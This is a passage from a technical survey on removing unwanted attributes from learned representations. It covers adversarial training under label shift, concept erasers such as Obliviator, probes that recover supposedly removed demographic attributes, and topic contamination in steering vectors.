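Two further experiments made the frequencies differ more. One removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and adapted to the full USPS collection. The other kept only zeros and ones in both collections and removed 70% of the zeros from MNIST. The decline was larger in these experiments, whose results were averaged over five random seeds.

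The bound predicts a substantial loss here. If all digits are equally common in USPS and in MNIST before thinning, the digits 0 to 4 make up half of USPS but only 1.5/6.5, or 23%, of the thinned MNIST. The total variation between the two label distributions is therefore 0.27. The argument for two classes also holds for ten, so exact invariance makes the joint error at least 0.27. The same calculation for zeros and ones also gives 0.27.

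### Correcting for the label frequencies

If the loss comes from the difference in label frequencies, it should disappear when adversarial training corrects for that difference. Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested this with the class weights described earlier. They kept only 30% of the source images in the first half of the classes, then compared ordinary adversarial training with two weighted versions, one that estimated the weights during training and one that used the true weights, which require labels from the new domain.

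The table gives percentage accuracy in the new domain for MNIST and USPS digits and for VisDA, where the shift is from synthetic to real images.

| Training | Digits, full source | Digits, thinned source | VisDA, full source | VisDA, thinned source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 77.2 | 75.7 | 48.4 | 49.0 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 93.2 | 83.2 | 61.9 | 52.9 |
| Estimated weights | 94.9 | 92.5 | 63.5 | 60.2 |
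| True weights | 95.3 | 94.5 | 64.2 | 62.1 |

Thinning the source data lowered the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training by 9.9 percentage points on digits and 9.0 on VisDA. With the true weights, accuracy fell by 0.8 and 2.1 points, so the correction removes most of the loss. Some of the remaining loss may come from having fewer source images, since thinning also lowered accuracy on digits by 1.5 points without any adaptation. The estimated weights did a little worse than the true ones because they never fully converged to them.

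The weighted versions change both the adversary's comparison and the task loss, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues also tried each change alone, using the true weights. On the thinned digits, with the same images and network, reweighting the task loss raised accuracy only from 83.2% to 84.5%, while reweighting the adversary's comparison raised it to 94.4%. This is good evidence that most of the lost accuracy came from training the encoder to match two distributions that should differ.

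The errors fit this explanation. Ordinary training merged digits that were too common in the new domain with digits that were too rare there. A surplus of zeros would let the adversary identify the domain, so the encoder maps some zeros to the representations of other digits.

An adversary that also receives the classifier's predictions has the same problem, as the extended bound implies. With this adversary, thinning the source digits lowered the classifier's accuracy from 95.7% to 88.2%, and using the true weights raised it to 94.8%. On a thinned version of Office-Home, a set of object images, ordinary adversarial training was hardly more accurate than no adaptation (51.8% against 51.3%), and using estimated weights raised accuracy to 57.6%.

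Tachet des Combes and colleagues also made 100 digit tasks by choosing random subsets of the classes. Training with estimated weights beat ordinary training in all 100 tasks, by 6.55% on average, and the gain tended to grow with the divergence between the label distributions.

All these accuracies are the highest each method reached during training. This favours ordinary training, whose accuracy declines after its peak. Reporting the peak also explains how ordinary training had an error of only 17% on the thinned digits when exact invariance would make the joint error about 0.27. Unless the network also misclassified about 10% of the source images, the two domains still differed in Z when accuracy peaked. A user without labels from the new domain cannot tell when accuracy peaks and might train well past that point.

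### Census incomes: the right trend, but not a test of size

Zhao and Gordon varied the penalty weight. Their network predicted from 1994 US census data whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, while an adversary tried to recover the person's gender from the last hidden layer. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much, so the base-rate gap was 0.197.

They recorded the joint error and the parity gap, which is the difference between the shares of men and women for whom the network predicts a high income. The last column shows the smallest joint error that the theorem allows, which is the base-rate gap minus the parity gap.

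| Penalty weight | Joint error | Parity gap | Smallest joint error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

The joint error rises as the parity gap falls, which agrees with the theorem. But the experiment does not test the size of the lower bound, because every measured error is far above it. The network made so many errors even without an adversary that none of these settings was likely to bring the error close to the bound.

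The size of the increases in joint error does not track the floor either. Between no adversary and a weight of 5, the floor rises by 0.157 but the joint error rises by only 0.020, even though the network closes more than four fifths of the parity gap. The error probably rises so little because many people's census answers make either income class about equally likely, so changing the prediction for them adds few errors. Between weights of 5 and 50, the parity gap shrinks by only 0.004 while the joint error rises by 0.065, more than three times the earlier increase.

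Most of that last increase was avoidable. Predicting a low income for everyone gives a parity gap of zero and a joint error of 0.310 + 0.113 = 0.423. Using the weight-5 network for seven in eight people, chosen at random, and predicting a low income for the rest would give a parity gap of 0.028, the same as the weight-50 network, but a joint error of 0.311 instead of 0.360. The published figures also imply that the weight-50 network was wrong about 12.4% of women, while predicting a low income for every woman would be wrong about only 11.3%.

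The rise from 0.275 to 0.360 mostly reflects a penalty set too high, so it overstates how much accuracy must be lost to achieve fairness. The part up to 0.295 may have been necessary, but the theorem doesn't prove that it was. The experiment also measured parity only in the predictions, so a new probe might have recovered gender from the hidden layer at any of these penalty weights.

### Obliviator: erasing in small steps

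Many methods for erasing information from trained representations produce a single result, which gives only one point on the trade-off curve. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti designed Obliviator, the method in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, to erase information gradually so that they could track the loss of accuracy along the way.

Obliviator measures dependence with HSIC, the criterion described earlier. HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between f(Z) and g(A) over a series of function pairs f and g, each chosen to make the covariance as large as possible. The kernel favours smooth functions, because in a finite sample some jagged function will always fit A by chance.

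Each round of the method has two steps:

1. A small neural network maps the current representation to a new Z. Training lowers the HSIC between Z and A. It also raises the HSIC between Z and the original embedding, between Z and the input to this round and, when labels are available, between Z and Y.
2. The method solves for functions of Z that have no covariance with A in the kernel's feature space and as much as possible with the quantities to be kept. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

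Unlike the kernel erasers described earlier, which protect only one fixed set of features, Obliviator searches for a Z from which no smooth function can recover A. One round is not enough to find such a Z. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder without the second step, its accuracy on both gender and profession fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated, and gender was still recoverable.

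After each round they trained ten new probes, three neural networks and seven support vector machines (classifiers that separate groups with a curved boundary), and recorded the highest accuracy. In one trial the neural networks predicted gender no better than chance, while a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. The networks matched that accuracy once the second step had reduced the number of dimensions, so the information had been present but hard for them to learn. A curve based on neural networks alone would have shown complete erasure too early.

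### What Obliviator's curves look like

The main test used Bias in Bios, the collection of short biographies also used to test LEACE. The target was one of 28 professions and the attribute was gender. Men wrote or were the subject of 53.7% of the biographies, so a probe that always predicts "male" is 53.7% accurate. Two other tests used tweets. Their attribute was whether the tweet was in African American English or Standard American English, and the target was either the tweet's mood or whether it mentioned another user.

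On BERT embeddings, Obliviator reduced the probes' accuracy to nearly that of always guessing the majority class in every test. The best earlier method left it 8 to 14 percentage points above that baseline. Obliviator also kept higher accuracy on the target than the earlier methods at every level of leakage.

When the eraser had labels for Y, it removed dialect from the tweets with very little loss of accuracy. The loss was clearly larger without labels, because the method can then preserve information about Y only indirectly, by keeping Z similar to the original embedding as a whole. The version with labels also kept more accuracy on biographies, particularly in the last stages.

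Those last stages are also the slowest. On BERT's embeddings of the biographies, Obliviator, run without profession labels, took 22 seconds to lower the gender probe's accuracy from 99.4% to 70%. It took 324 seconds, two thirds of the total time, to lower it from 60% to the accuracy of always guessing the majority gender.

GPT-2 gave almost the same curve as BERT, but a Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave a better one, with higher accuracy on profession at the same leakage. On embeddings from a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, the version that used profession labels removed gender with only a mild loss. Akbari and colleagues suggest that more capable models separate gender from profession more cleanly, so an eraser can remove gender without removing profession.

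### When the sample is skewed

In one experiment on tweets, Akbari and colleagues controlled the dependence between mood (Y) and dialect (A). In the most skewed sample, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad tweets were in African American English. The representations came from DeepMoji, a network trained on tweets with emoji, and the eraser did not use mood labels. The table gives accuracy on mood, in per cent, before erasure and at two later stages. The last column gives an upper bound on accuracy under exact invariance, derived below.

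| Happy tweets in African American English | Before erasure | Dialect probe at 65% | Dialect probe at 55% | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4 | 74.8 | 74.5 | 100 |
| 60% | 75.6 | 72.9 | 69.6 | 91.7 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 68.8 | 62.8 | 85.7 |
| 80% | 72.4 | 64.1 | 57.8 | 81.3 |

Erasure lowered accuracy by less than 1 point without skew and by 14.6 points with the strongest skew. Akbari and colleagues explain that a skewed sample gives a biased estimate of the true dependence between the representation and the attribute.

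The base-rate theorem gives a more specific explanation. If the two moods are equally common, the base-rate gap in the most skewed sample is 0.6, so no eraser can make Z invariant on that sample without losing much of the information about mood. The test tweets were probably not skewed, because accuracy before erasure fell slightly as the skew increased. In a skewed test set, dialect would have been a strong clue to mood, so accuracy should have risen. The theorem requires no loss on balanced test data, but the classifier still loses accuracy because it has to use a Z that was made invariant on other data.

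The size of this effect can be calculated. Suppose that a classifier on Z is right about all sad tweets in African American English and all happy ones in Standard American English. Let a be the share of happy African American English tweets that it labels happy, and d the share of sad Standard American English tweets that it labels happy. Invariance on the skewed sample requires equal shares of "happy" labels in the two dialects:

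0.8a = 0.2 + 0.8d

Therefore a − d = 0.25, and the error rates on these two kinds of tweet, 1 − a and d, add up to 0.75. Each kind makes up a quarter of a balanced test set, so the classifier mislabels at least 18.75% of all tweets. No other choice does better, so the ceiling in the table is 81.3%. The measured accuracies are all lower because mood is hard to predict from these representations even before erasure, but they fall in much the same way as the ceiling.

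Erasing dialect using an unrepresentative sample can therefore reduce accuracy even if dialect and mood are unrelated in the population the system serves. Collecting a balanced sample would avoid that loss without changing the eraser.

### A different eraser on the same embeddings

In October 2026, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* added curves for the same biographies and the same four language models. Simai and colleagues varied the strength of removal directly by training a separate autoencoder for each value of λ, the weight on independence from gender. Their method does not use profession labels. The table compares it with Obliviator at about the same leakage. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions without and with profession labels.

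| Embeddings | Accuracy of the gender probe | Profession accuracy, Obliviator | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| Llama | about 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

On BERT, the new method kept 13 points more accuracy than Obliviator with labels and 18 points more than Obliviator without them. On the tweets, it matched Obliviator with labels for mentions and beat it for mood when leakage was low.

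Simai and colleagues attribute the difference to their use of reconstruction, where Obliviator uses HSIC, to preserve information.

For every method, they trained each setting with five random seeds and reported the seed with the best trade-off, so a typical run would do somewhat worse. The main curves use neural networks as probes, not the support vector machines that had exposed hidden leakage in Obliviator's trials, although an appendix reports additional probes. Stronger probes might find more gender information in either method's output.

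### The model, the eraser or the world

Akbari and colleagues concluded from the mild loss on DeepSeek that a model's trade-off reflects what that model has learned and is "not necessarily an inherent real-world link". The result supports part of this conclusion, because the biographies and labels were the same for all four models, so differences between the curves cannot come from the relationship between gender and profession.

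But the new curves show that much of the loss came from the erasure method. Going from BERT to DeepSeek raised the profession accuracy of Obliviator's labelled version from 61% to 70%. With the autoencoder, accuracy rose only from 74% to 76%. Most of the apparent entanglement in BERT disappeared when the autoencoder erased gender from the same embeddings.

A better language model cannot remove the real-world link between gender and profession. An embedding contains no information about a person that was not in the biography, so no embedding can allow a better trade-off between invariance and accuracy than the text itself. The best trade-off for the text depends on how gender and profession are related among the people described.

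Computing the exact floor requires the shares of men and women in each of the 28 professions, but the classifier's predictions give a rough substitute. Before erasure, the share of men and the share of women assigned to a profession differed by an average of 0.0204 on BERT and 0.0205 on DeepSeek. If these are plain averages over the professions, the 28 differences add up to about 0.57. Half of that, 0.29, is the total variation distance between the predicted professions of men and women. The averages for the two models are nearly identical, as expected if they mainly reflect the biographies.

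If the true professions of men and women differ by about as much, exact invariance makes the joint error at least 0.29. Women account for 46.3% of the biographies, so the average error is at least 0.463 × 0.29, or about 13%, and no classifier on a perfectly erased representation can exceed about 87% accuracy. This is only an estimate, because a classifier may exaggerate or understate the real differences. It still shows that the link between gender and profession limits accuracy by itself, and that this limit is well above the accuracies in the table.

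The 13 points that Obliviator lost on BERT relative to the autoencoder were therefore avoidable, assuming the probes were strong enough. It is unclear whether the autoencoder's own loss was avoidable. That loss may have been about 5 points, since the linear classifier in the LEACE experiment reached 79.3% on BERT's embeddings before erasure, though the two experiments used different classifiers. A floor that assumes perfect predictions cannot show whether the loss was avoidable, because this task, like predicting the census incomes, is noisy.

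The same conversion can also help check whether gender was erased. After Obliviator, the average difference on BERT was still 0.0147, which corresponds to a total variation of 0.21. Someone who saw only the predicted professions could guess gender with a balanced accuracy of about 60%, which is too high if the representation no longer contains gender. The average may give common professions more weight, in which case the conversion does not apply, or the figure may come from an earlier round. If neither is true, the probes missed some remaining gender information.

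A measured curve can thus shift because a better eraser raises the accuracy at a given leakage, or because a better probe raises the measured leakage at a given accuracy. Each point shows that some accuracy is possible while certain probes fail, but no number of points can prove that a higher accuracy is impossible. That requires a lower bound that accounts for the noise within each group, or an experiment that changes only the invariance requirement. The reweighted adversary on the thinned digits came closest to such an experiment, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy.

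## Studies that try to recover the removed attribute

To check whether adversarial training has removed an attribute, researchers freeze the encoder, train a probe on its output, and compare the probe's accuracy with the adversary's at the end of training. Often the adversary is at chance but the probe is clearly better than chance, which shows that the representation still leaks the attribute. Part of this leakage can be the minimum that any accurate classifier must have when the attribute A and the label Y are correlated. The rest comes from the training method or a weak adversary, and the impossibility theorems don't explain it.

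### What an adversary at chance proves

Let C be the adversary's cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability that it gives to the correct value of A. C equals H(A | Z) plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of A given Z and the adversary's. A divergence is never negative, so C is at least H(A | Z), and therefore:

I(Z; A) = H(A) − H(A | Z) ≥ H(A) − C

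If two dialects are equally common, H(A) is 1 bit. An adversary that always predicts 50% for each dialect has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, so the inequality shows only that Z contains at least 0 bits about the dialect, which is true of every representation.

The encoder is trained to raise C. It can do this by removing information, which raises H(A | Z), or by making the adversary worse than the best possible classifier, which raises the divergence. The objective rewards both equally. Suppose Z is +1 for one dialect and −1 for the other. The adversary learns which sign goes with which dialect, the encoder swaps the signs, and the adversary has to relearn them. Its accuracy over many cycles can average 50%, although Z determines the dialect at every step. A probe doesn't have this problem because it is trained after the encoder has stopped changing.

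A probe's cross-entropy gives only a lower bound on the information Z carries about the removed attribute, and the bound holds only when the cross-entropy is measured on data the probe has not trained on. A probe that memorises its training examples can reach zero cross-entropy on them even if Z is pure noise.

### Tweets whose authors' dialect, gender and age remain

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, made this comparison on tweets. One task was to predict a tweet's sentiment, with the emoji removed from the text and used as the label. The other was to predict whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The attributes to be removed were dialect (African-American or Standard American English, as a stand-in for race), gender and age. An existing model supplied the dialect labels. The gender and age labels came from a collection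 of up to 1,000 tweets from each of 436 users.

Each experiment used about 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets, balanced so that the attribute and the task label were independent and guessing gave 50% accuracy on both. The encoder was a small recurrent network. The adversary and the probe had the same design and trained on the same tweets. Each had one hidden layer of 300 units.

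For sentiment and dialect, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data, its accuracy was 49.0%, but a new probe reached 56.0%. The other pairs gave similar results. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Task and attribute | Probe, no adversary in training | Probe, after adversarial training | Task accuracy without and with the adversary |
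|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, dialect | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4, 64.7 |
| Mentions, dialect | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2, 81.5 |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5, 75.6 |
| Mentions, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7, 72.5 |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the measurable dialect leakage in the first row, but less than a fifth of the gender leakage. With 10,000 test tweets, sampling error is about ±1 percentage point, so chance does not explain the probes' success.

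One possible explanation is that the encoder and adversary had removed the attributes thoroughly from the representations of the training tweets but not from those of new ones. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by training probes on 90% of the training tweets and testing them on the other 10%. Accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 64.3%, so the attributes could be recovered even from tweets used to train the encoder and adversary. On 166,000 tweets that no network had been trained on, the dialect probe's accuracy was 59.7%, higher than before.

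They also looked for the source of the leakage by combining parts of two encoders, one trained without an adversary and one trained with five. The probe predicted dialect with 67.8% accuracy when the recurrent layers came from the encoder trained without an adversary and the word embeddings came from the other. Swapping the parts reduced accuracy to 59.3%, so most of the leakage came from the recurrent layers. Rare words also contributed. Tweets that the probes consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the probes disagreed, perhaps because training had updated the embeddings of those words too few times.

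### Larger adversaries and several at once

To test whether a stronger adversary would remove more information, Elazar and Goldberg enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000. The effect was inconsistent. For sentiment and dialect, no larger adversary removed more than the original. For gender, 8,000 units lowered the probe's accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4%. For age, 500 units lowered it from 57.3% to 54.3%, but 5,000 units raised it to 60.2%, slightly above the accuracy with no adversary.

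Raising the penalty weight λ was no more reliable, and at λ = 5 the sentiment classifier's accuracy fell to 50%. Training against five adversaries with different starting weights worked better, lowering the probe's accuracy to 54.8% for dialect, 54.1% for gender and 55.7% for age. With ten adversaries, the sentiment classifier failed to train. Some of these gains may come from selection, since Elazar and Goldberg tried over a dozen settings and compared them on the same development tweets.

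A second version of the dialect experiment used skewed training data, in which 80% of the tweets with one sentiment were in one dialect, compared with 20% of the tweets with the other sentiment. Without an adversary, the probe predicted the dialect correctly 73.5% of the time. One adversary lowered this to 60.6%, while larger ones left it between 63.8% and 69.4%. Five adversaries lowered it to 58.6%, but sentiment accuracy fell from 79.5% to 71.5%.

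### Whether the probes had learned something general

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, repeated the gender and age experiments in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They objected that the original training and test tweets were random subsamples of a single collection, so a probe could exploit accidental patterns in it. With only 436 authors, for instance, the probe could do well by recognising individual writers.

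They set aside 10,000 tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data. After adversarial training, probes predicted gender with 53.7% accuracy and age with 53.5%, still above chance but lower than in the original study. They then applied the same probes to other collections, including blogs, hotel reviews and tweets by 100 new authors. Accuracy was almost always within 2 points of 50%. The main exception was age in blogs, at 55.1%.

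Probes on the encoder trained without an adversary failed in the same way. Their accuracy at predicting age fell from 67.9% on the held-out tweets to between 50% and 51% on other data. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the bias in the original study was specific to its sample and would not affect decisions about new people.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Moving a probe to a new collection tests whether its decision rule carries over, and the rule can fail because gender appears in different features there. A new probe trained on labelled blogs might succeed where the old one failed. The criticism also doesn't cover the dialect results, which came from a much larger corpus with 2.8 million users.

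### A larger search for leakage

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, replaced the single probe with AutoML, software that automatically searches over many classifier types and settings. They tested eight removal methods on six datasets, with about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 AutoML fits. They measured recovery by accuracy and by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other. Guessing at random gives an AUC of 0.5, regardless of the groups' sizes.

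At strong settings, recovery of the attribute fell to about chance for methods that add randomness to the representation or round it to a few values. It stayed well above chance at many or all settings for methods that did neither, including the one with a gradient reversal layer. On COMPAS, a dataset about repeat offending, the gradient reversal method gave similar predictions to both groups, but the probes could still recover the attribute from its hidden layer. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that a weak final classifier can make a model look fair. If A and Y are correlated, a classifier that predicts Y poorly will also give predictions that differ less between groups.

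They explain the pattern with a theorem. If every layer maps different inputs to different outputs, the network loses no information, so I(Z; A) = I(X; A). They assume only that the activation function is one-to-one, which is not enough, because a layer's weights can merge inputs before the activation function applies. LEACE, for example, removes a direction with a linear map. The theorem still shows that a network can squeeze the groups so close together that its adversary fails, without removing any information. Rounding or noise can then destroy the small differences that remain.

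### Age prediction from mouse tissue

*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, March 2026) shows the same gap between adversary and probe in a biological setting. The researchers trained networks to predict a mouse's age from its gene activity. The unwanted attributes were sex, tissue, sequencing platform and the study that supplied the sample. The researchers combined several public datasets and held out one at a time, so a network that relied on the quirks of particular studies would do badly.

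The training setup favored the adversary. It was a large network with a separate branch for each attribute, and it was updated five times for every two adversarial updates to the encoder. Its loss nevertheless rose and then levelled off, and its predictions became less correlated with the true attributes, so by the usual standard the removal had worked.

Paul and colleagues then trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, on the finished representations, and it recovered considerable information about the attributes. They compared its balanced accuracy with that of probes trained on shuffled labels, a baseline for chance performance on attributes with many unequal categories. Balanced accuracy fell as they strengthened the adversary, though not at every step, and remained above this baseline.

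Because a linear probe succeeded, the large adversary probably failed because of the training process, not a lack of capacity. Model selection may also have contributed, since Paul and colleagues kept the version of each network that predicted age best, which may not have been the version with the least leakage.

### How much of the leakage was unavoidable

In the balanced tweets, the base-rate gap is zero, so the theorem does not imply any leakage. On a noisy task, the most accurate predictions can still differ between groups, for example if sentiment is easier to detect in one dialect. But the theorem does not explain why a probe could identify the dialect of 63.1% of the tweets in the mentions task. Those results are evidence about how adversarial training performs and do not establish a theoretical limit.

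The results for the skewed tweets are less clear. In the training data, a probe could identify the dialect 80% of the time from perfect sentiment predictions alone. Elazar and Goldberg avoided this problem by training and testing their probes on balanced tweets, where sentiment is unrelated to dialect and the same predictions would give the probe only 50% accuracy.

But their classifier was far from perfect, and its accuracy suggests that it used dialect as a clue. A classifier that treats the dialects alike is equally accurate on balanced and skewed tweets. With an 80/20 skew, any extra accuracy on the skewed tweets equals 0.3 times the difference between the dialects in the share of balanced tweets labelled positive. With one adversary, the network scored 76.8%, presumably on skewed tweets, against 67.4% for a network trained and tested on balanced ones. If 67.4% is the best possible on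 balanced tweets, that difference is at least 0.31, and the sentiment predictions alone identify the dialect about 66% of the time. Removing this leakage would therefore mean losing the extra accuracy. The probe identified the dialect only 60.6% of the time, so either it was weak or the two sets of tweets were not equally difficult.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) separate the two kinds of leakage more directly in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* They trained probes on all the data and also within each value of Y, where leakage cannot come from the base-rate gap. They compared ordinary training with a method that aims at conditional invariance, and widened the base-rate gaps by deleting half of the positive examples in one group. In the datasets below, the attribute is sex, except in the crime data, where it is whether a community has a large Black population.

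| Dataset | Probe AUC, ordinary training | Probe AUC, conditional method | Same, within classes | Task AUC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.90, 0.89 |
| Communities and crime | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.85, 0.85 |
| US census income | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.89, 0.86 |
| Chest X-rays, fluid in the lungs | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.84, 0.83 |

In the Dutch data, most of the leakage was unavoidable for an accurate classifier. The method removed nearly all the within-class leakage, but the overall AUC fell only to 0.68, because women and men differed by 0.42 in how often Y was positive. With a perfect classifier, a probe would have reached 0.71. In the X-rays, almost all of the leakage was avoidable. The network had encoded sex almost perfectly, although the task did not require it, and removing most of that information lowered task AUC by 0.01. The method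 did not remove all of the avoidable leakage, since the within-class AUC was still 0.59.

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) proves that when the test data follow the training distribution, removing information that ordinary training would have encoded always harms performance. The X-ray result suggests that the harm can be very small.

Parikh and colleagues also tested the impossibility result by comparing the joint error in 2,040 evaluations with the lower bound set by the base-rate gap and the difference in positive predictions. The joint error never fell below the bound. Their marginally invariant networks performed substantially worse on the task, with AUC in the Dutch data dropping from 0.90 to 0.71.

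The results of Cerrato and colleagues are mixed in this respect, since several of their datasets have base-rate gaps. But their strongest setting gives the task no weight, so a constant representation would satisfy the objective perfectly, and any leakage at that setting is a failure of training.

Separating the two kinds of leakage in the mouse study requires more information. If the original studies sampled mice of different ages, an accurate age prediction partly reveals which study a sample came from. Comparing the probe with one that receives only the mouse's true age would show how much of the leakage age explains. Leakage of sex would be avoidable if males and females had the same mix of ages. Paul and colleagues attribute the leakage to a limited adversary, to correlation between the attributes and age, and to a high value of J, the lowest joint error in the bound of Ben-David and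 colleagues. But J measures how well one classifier can serve two domains, so a high J does not by itself explain why a probe can tell them apart.

### Probes that are too weak

As with Obliviator, a classifier's decisions can show that a probe has missed information about the removed attribute. In the Dutch data, the network trained for conditional invariance gave positive predictions to women and men at rates that differed by 27 percentage points, so sex can be guessed from those predictions with a balanced accuracy of about 64%. The method's built-in adversary reached only 60%, even though it had access to the whole representation.

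A larger probe sometimes recovers little more than a small one. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, a 2018 study of gender in image classifiers, found that a one-layer probe recovered gender 68.8% of the time, while probes with two or four layers trained on the same data reached 70.5% to 71.0%. With a quarter of the data, a four-layer probe still reached 68.5%. But these classifiers had not been trained to hide gender. Adversarial training makes an attribute hard for one kind of network to find, so accuracy may differ much more between probes of different designs after such training.

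*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) describes an attack that can recover the removed attribute A when a probe trained directly on the censored representations fails. The attacker trains a separate, uncensored model on similar data, then trains a third network to convert censored representations into that model's representations, and finally trains a probe on the converted vectors. By the data-processing inequality, the conversion adds no information about A, but it can make the remaining information easier to learn.

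Limiting the accuracy of every possible probe requires the distributions of Z. Parikh and colleagues used fair normalizing flows, which make this possible because the encoders are invertible and their densities can be calculated. When they trained the flows for marginal invariance on the Dutch data, the estimated total variation limited any probe to a balanced accuracy of 51%. The reliability of this limit depends on how accurately the input data are modeled, and the encoder requires A as an input for each new example.

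### Recoverable information and information in use

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that a probe does not reliably identify what should be removed. For example, a probe for gender may rely on task features that merely correlate with gender. They prove that this can happen even when the gender features alone predict gender perfectly.

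A representation with two coordinates illustrates the problem. Let Y be 1 when the first coordinate is positive, and A be 1 when the second is positive. The data are four points: (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 3) and (1, −3). The second coordinate alone separates the two values of A, and the nearest points are at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The sum of the coordinates also separates them, and puts every point at a distance of √2. A linear probe that maximizes the margin, as logistic regression tends to do with long training, therefore gives both coordinates equal weight.

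Removing the direction that this probe uses leaves only the difference between the coordinates. The first two points then coincide, although they have different values of Y, so the removal has destroyed task information. The other two points stay apart and still reveal A.

Kumar and colleagues tested iterative nullspace projection, a method that repeatedly trains a linear probe to predict A and removes the direction the probe uses. They started with classifiers trained on examples that all had the same value of A. These classifiers had no reason to use A, so ideal removal would leave their accuracy unchanged. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and A was the presence of negation words such as "never". When A and the task label were correlated, projection eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing. Researchers who took this drop as evidence that the classifier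 used A would therefore be wrong.

They prove a related result for adversarial training, under the simplifying assumptions that a linear layer follows a fixed encoder and that training maximizes the margin. The adversary can be equally accurate on a representation that drops the attribute's features and on one that keeps some of them. The second gives the task classifier a wider margin, so training can select it.

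The experiments on contradictions are consistent with this. As the correlation increased, adversarial training lowered the probe's accuracy only to about κ, the share of examples in which the two labels agree. When both labels are balanced, κ is exactly the minimum leakage of a perfect classifier. But a probe accuracy of κ does not prove that only this unavoidable leakage remains, because features of the attribute itself could produce the same accuracy.

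To measure whether a classifier uses the attribute, they look at the examples where the usual correlation is reversed, such as contradictions without negation words. The spuriousness score is:

|1 − (accuracy on these examples) / (accuracy of a clean classifier on the same examples)|

If the classifier gets 60% of them right and a clean one gets 80% right, the score is 0.25. Adversarial training lowered the score on the contradiction task but left it well above zero. It made no significant difference on two sets of tweets from the same sources as Elazar and Goldberg's.

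Kumar and colleagues also object to treating a successful probe as proof of a biased classifier, since information can be present in Z without affecting the output. This objection matters when the concern is the fairness of a filter's decisions, which one can measure directly, but it matters less for privacy. If a company exports the vectors, a probe that recovers the attribute on new data demonstrates a leak, whichever features it relies on. Unused information can also affect the output later, as when refitting a classifier to LEACE's erased vectors widened the gap between men and women.

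One recommended test for any removal method is to give it a classifier that does not use the attribute and check that the resulting classifier still does not use it. Adversarial training failed this test on the contradiction task. The classifier's spuriousness score was low at first but began to rise after a few rounds of training against the adversary.

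## Steering language models after removing an unwanted attribute

Steering a language model towards one property can also introduce an unwanted one. If most of the formal texts used to build a "formality" vector are legal documents, the steered model may write formally but also drift towards law. Engineers can remove the unwanted attribute from the vector or from the activations that the vector changes. A cleaned vector must be applied more strongly to have the same effect. The theorems on invariance apply when the activations no longer carry the attribute, not when only the vector has been cleaned.

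### How a steering vector picks up a topic

The vector is the difference between the model's average activations, at one layer, on one set of texts that show the target concept and another set that do not:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

While the model generates text, the engineer adds αv to the activations at that layer. The strength α sets how far they move.

The vector v contains every average difference between the two sets. Suppose formality and topic contribute separately to the activations, and 90% of the formal texts but only 20% of the informal ones are about law. Then v contains the effect of formality plus 0.7 times the average difference between legal texts and others. The topic term disappears only if both sets have the same share of legal texts.

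Matched pairs reduce the problem. In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) generated 500 paragraphs expressing a stereotype about a country, such as that its people are always late, and had a language model write an unbiased counterpart to each. Subtracting one paragraph's representation from the other's cancels whatever the two share, but a systematic difference in length or tone would remain in the averaged vector.

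Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately made one topic dominate the example texts to test how much this harms steering. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text from 0 to 2 on each of concept presence, fluency and relevance to the instruction, then takes the harmonic mean of the three scores. They sorted the example texts into five topics and built two sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of the examples from a single topic.

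With the skewed set, the steering vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction of the planted topic, so the topic made up 72% of the vector's squared length. The AxBench score fell to 0.306, from 0.565 with the natural mix. Subtracting the component along the known topic direction raised the score to 0.583. This test is an easy case for the remedy, because the topics were clusters of activations and one direction describes a cluster's position well. A single direction may not describe style or length as well.

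### What it costs to remove an overlapping direction

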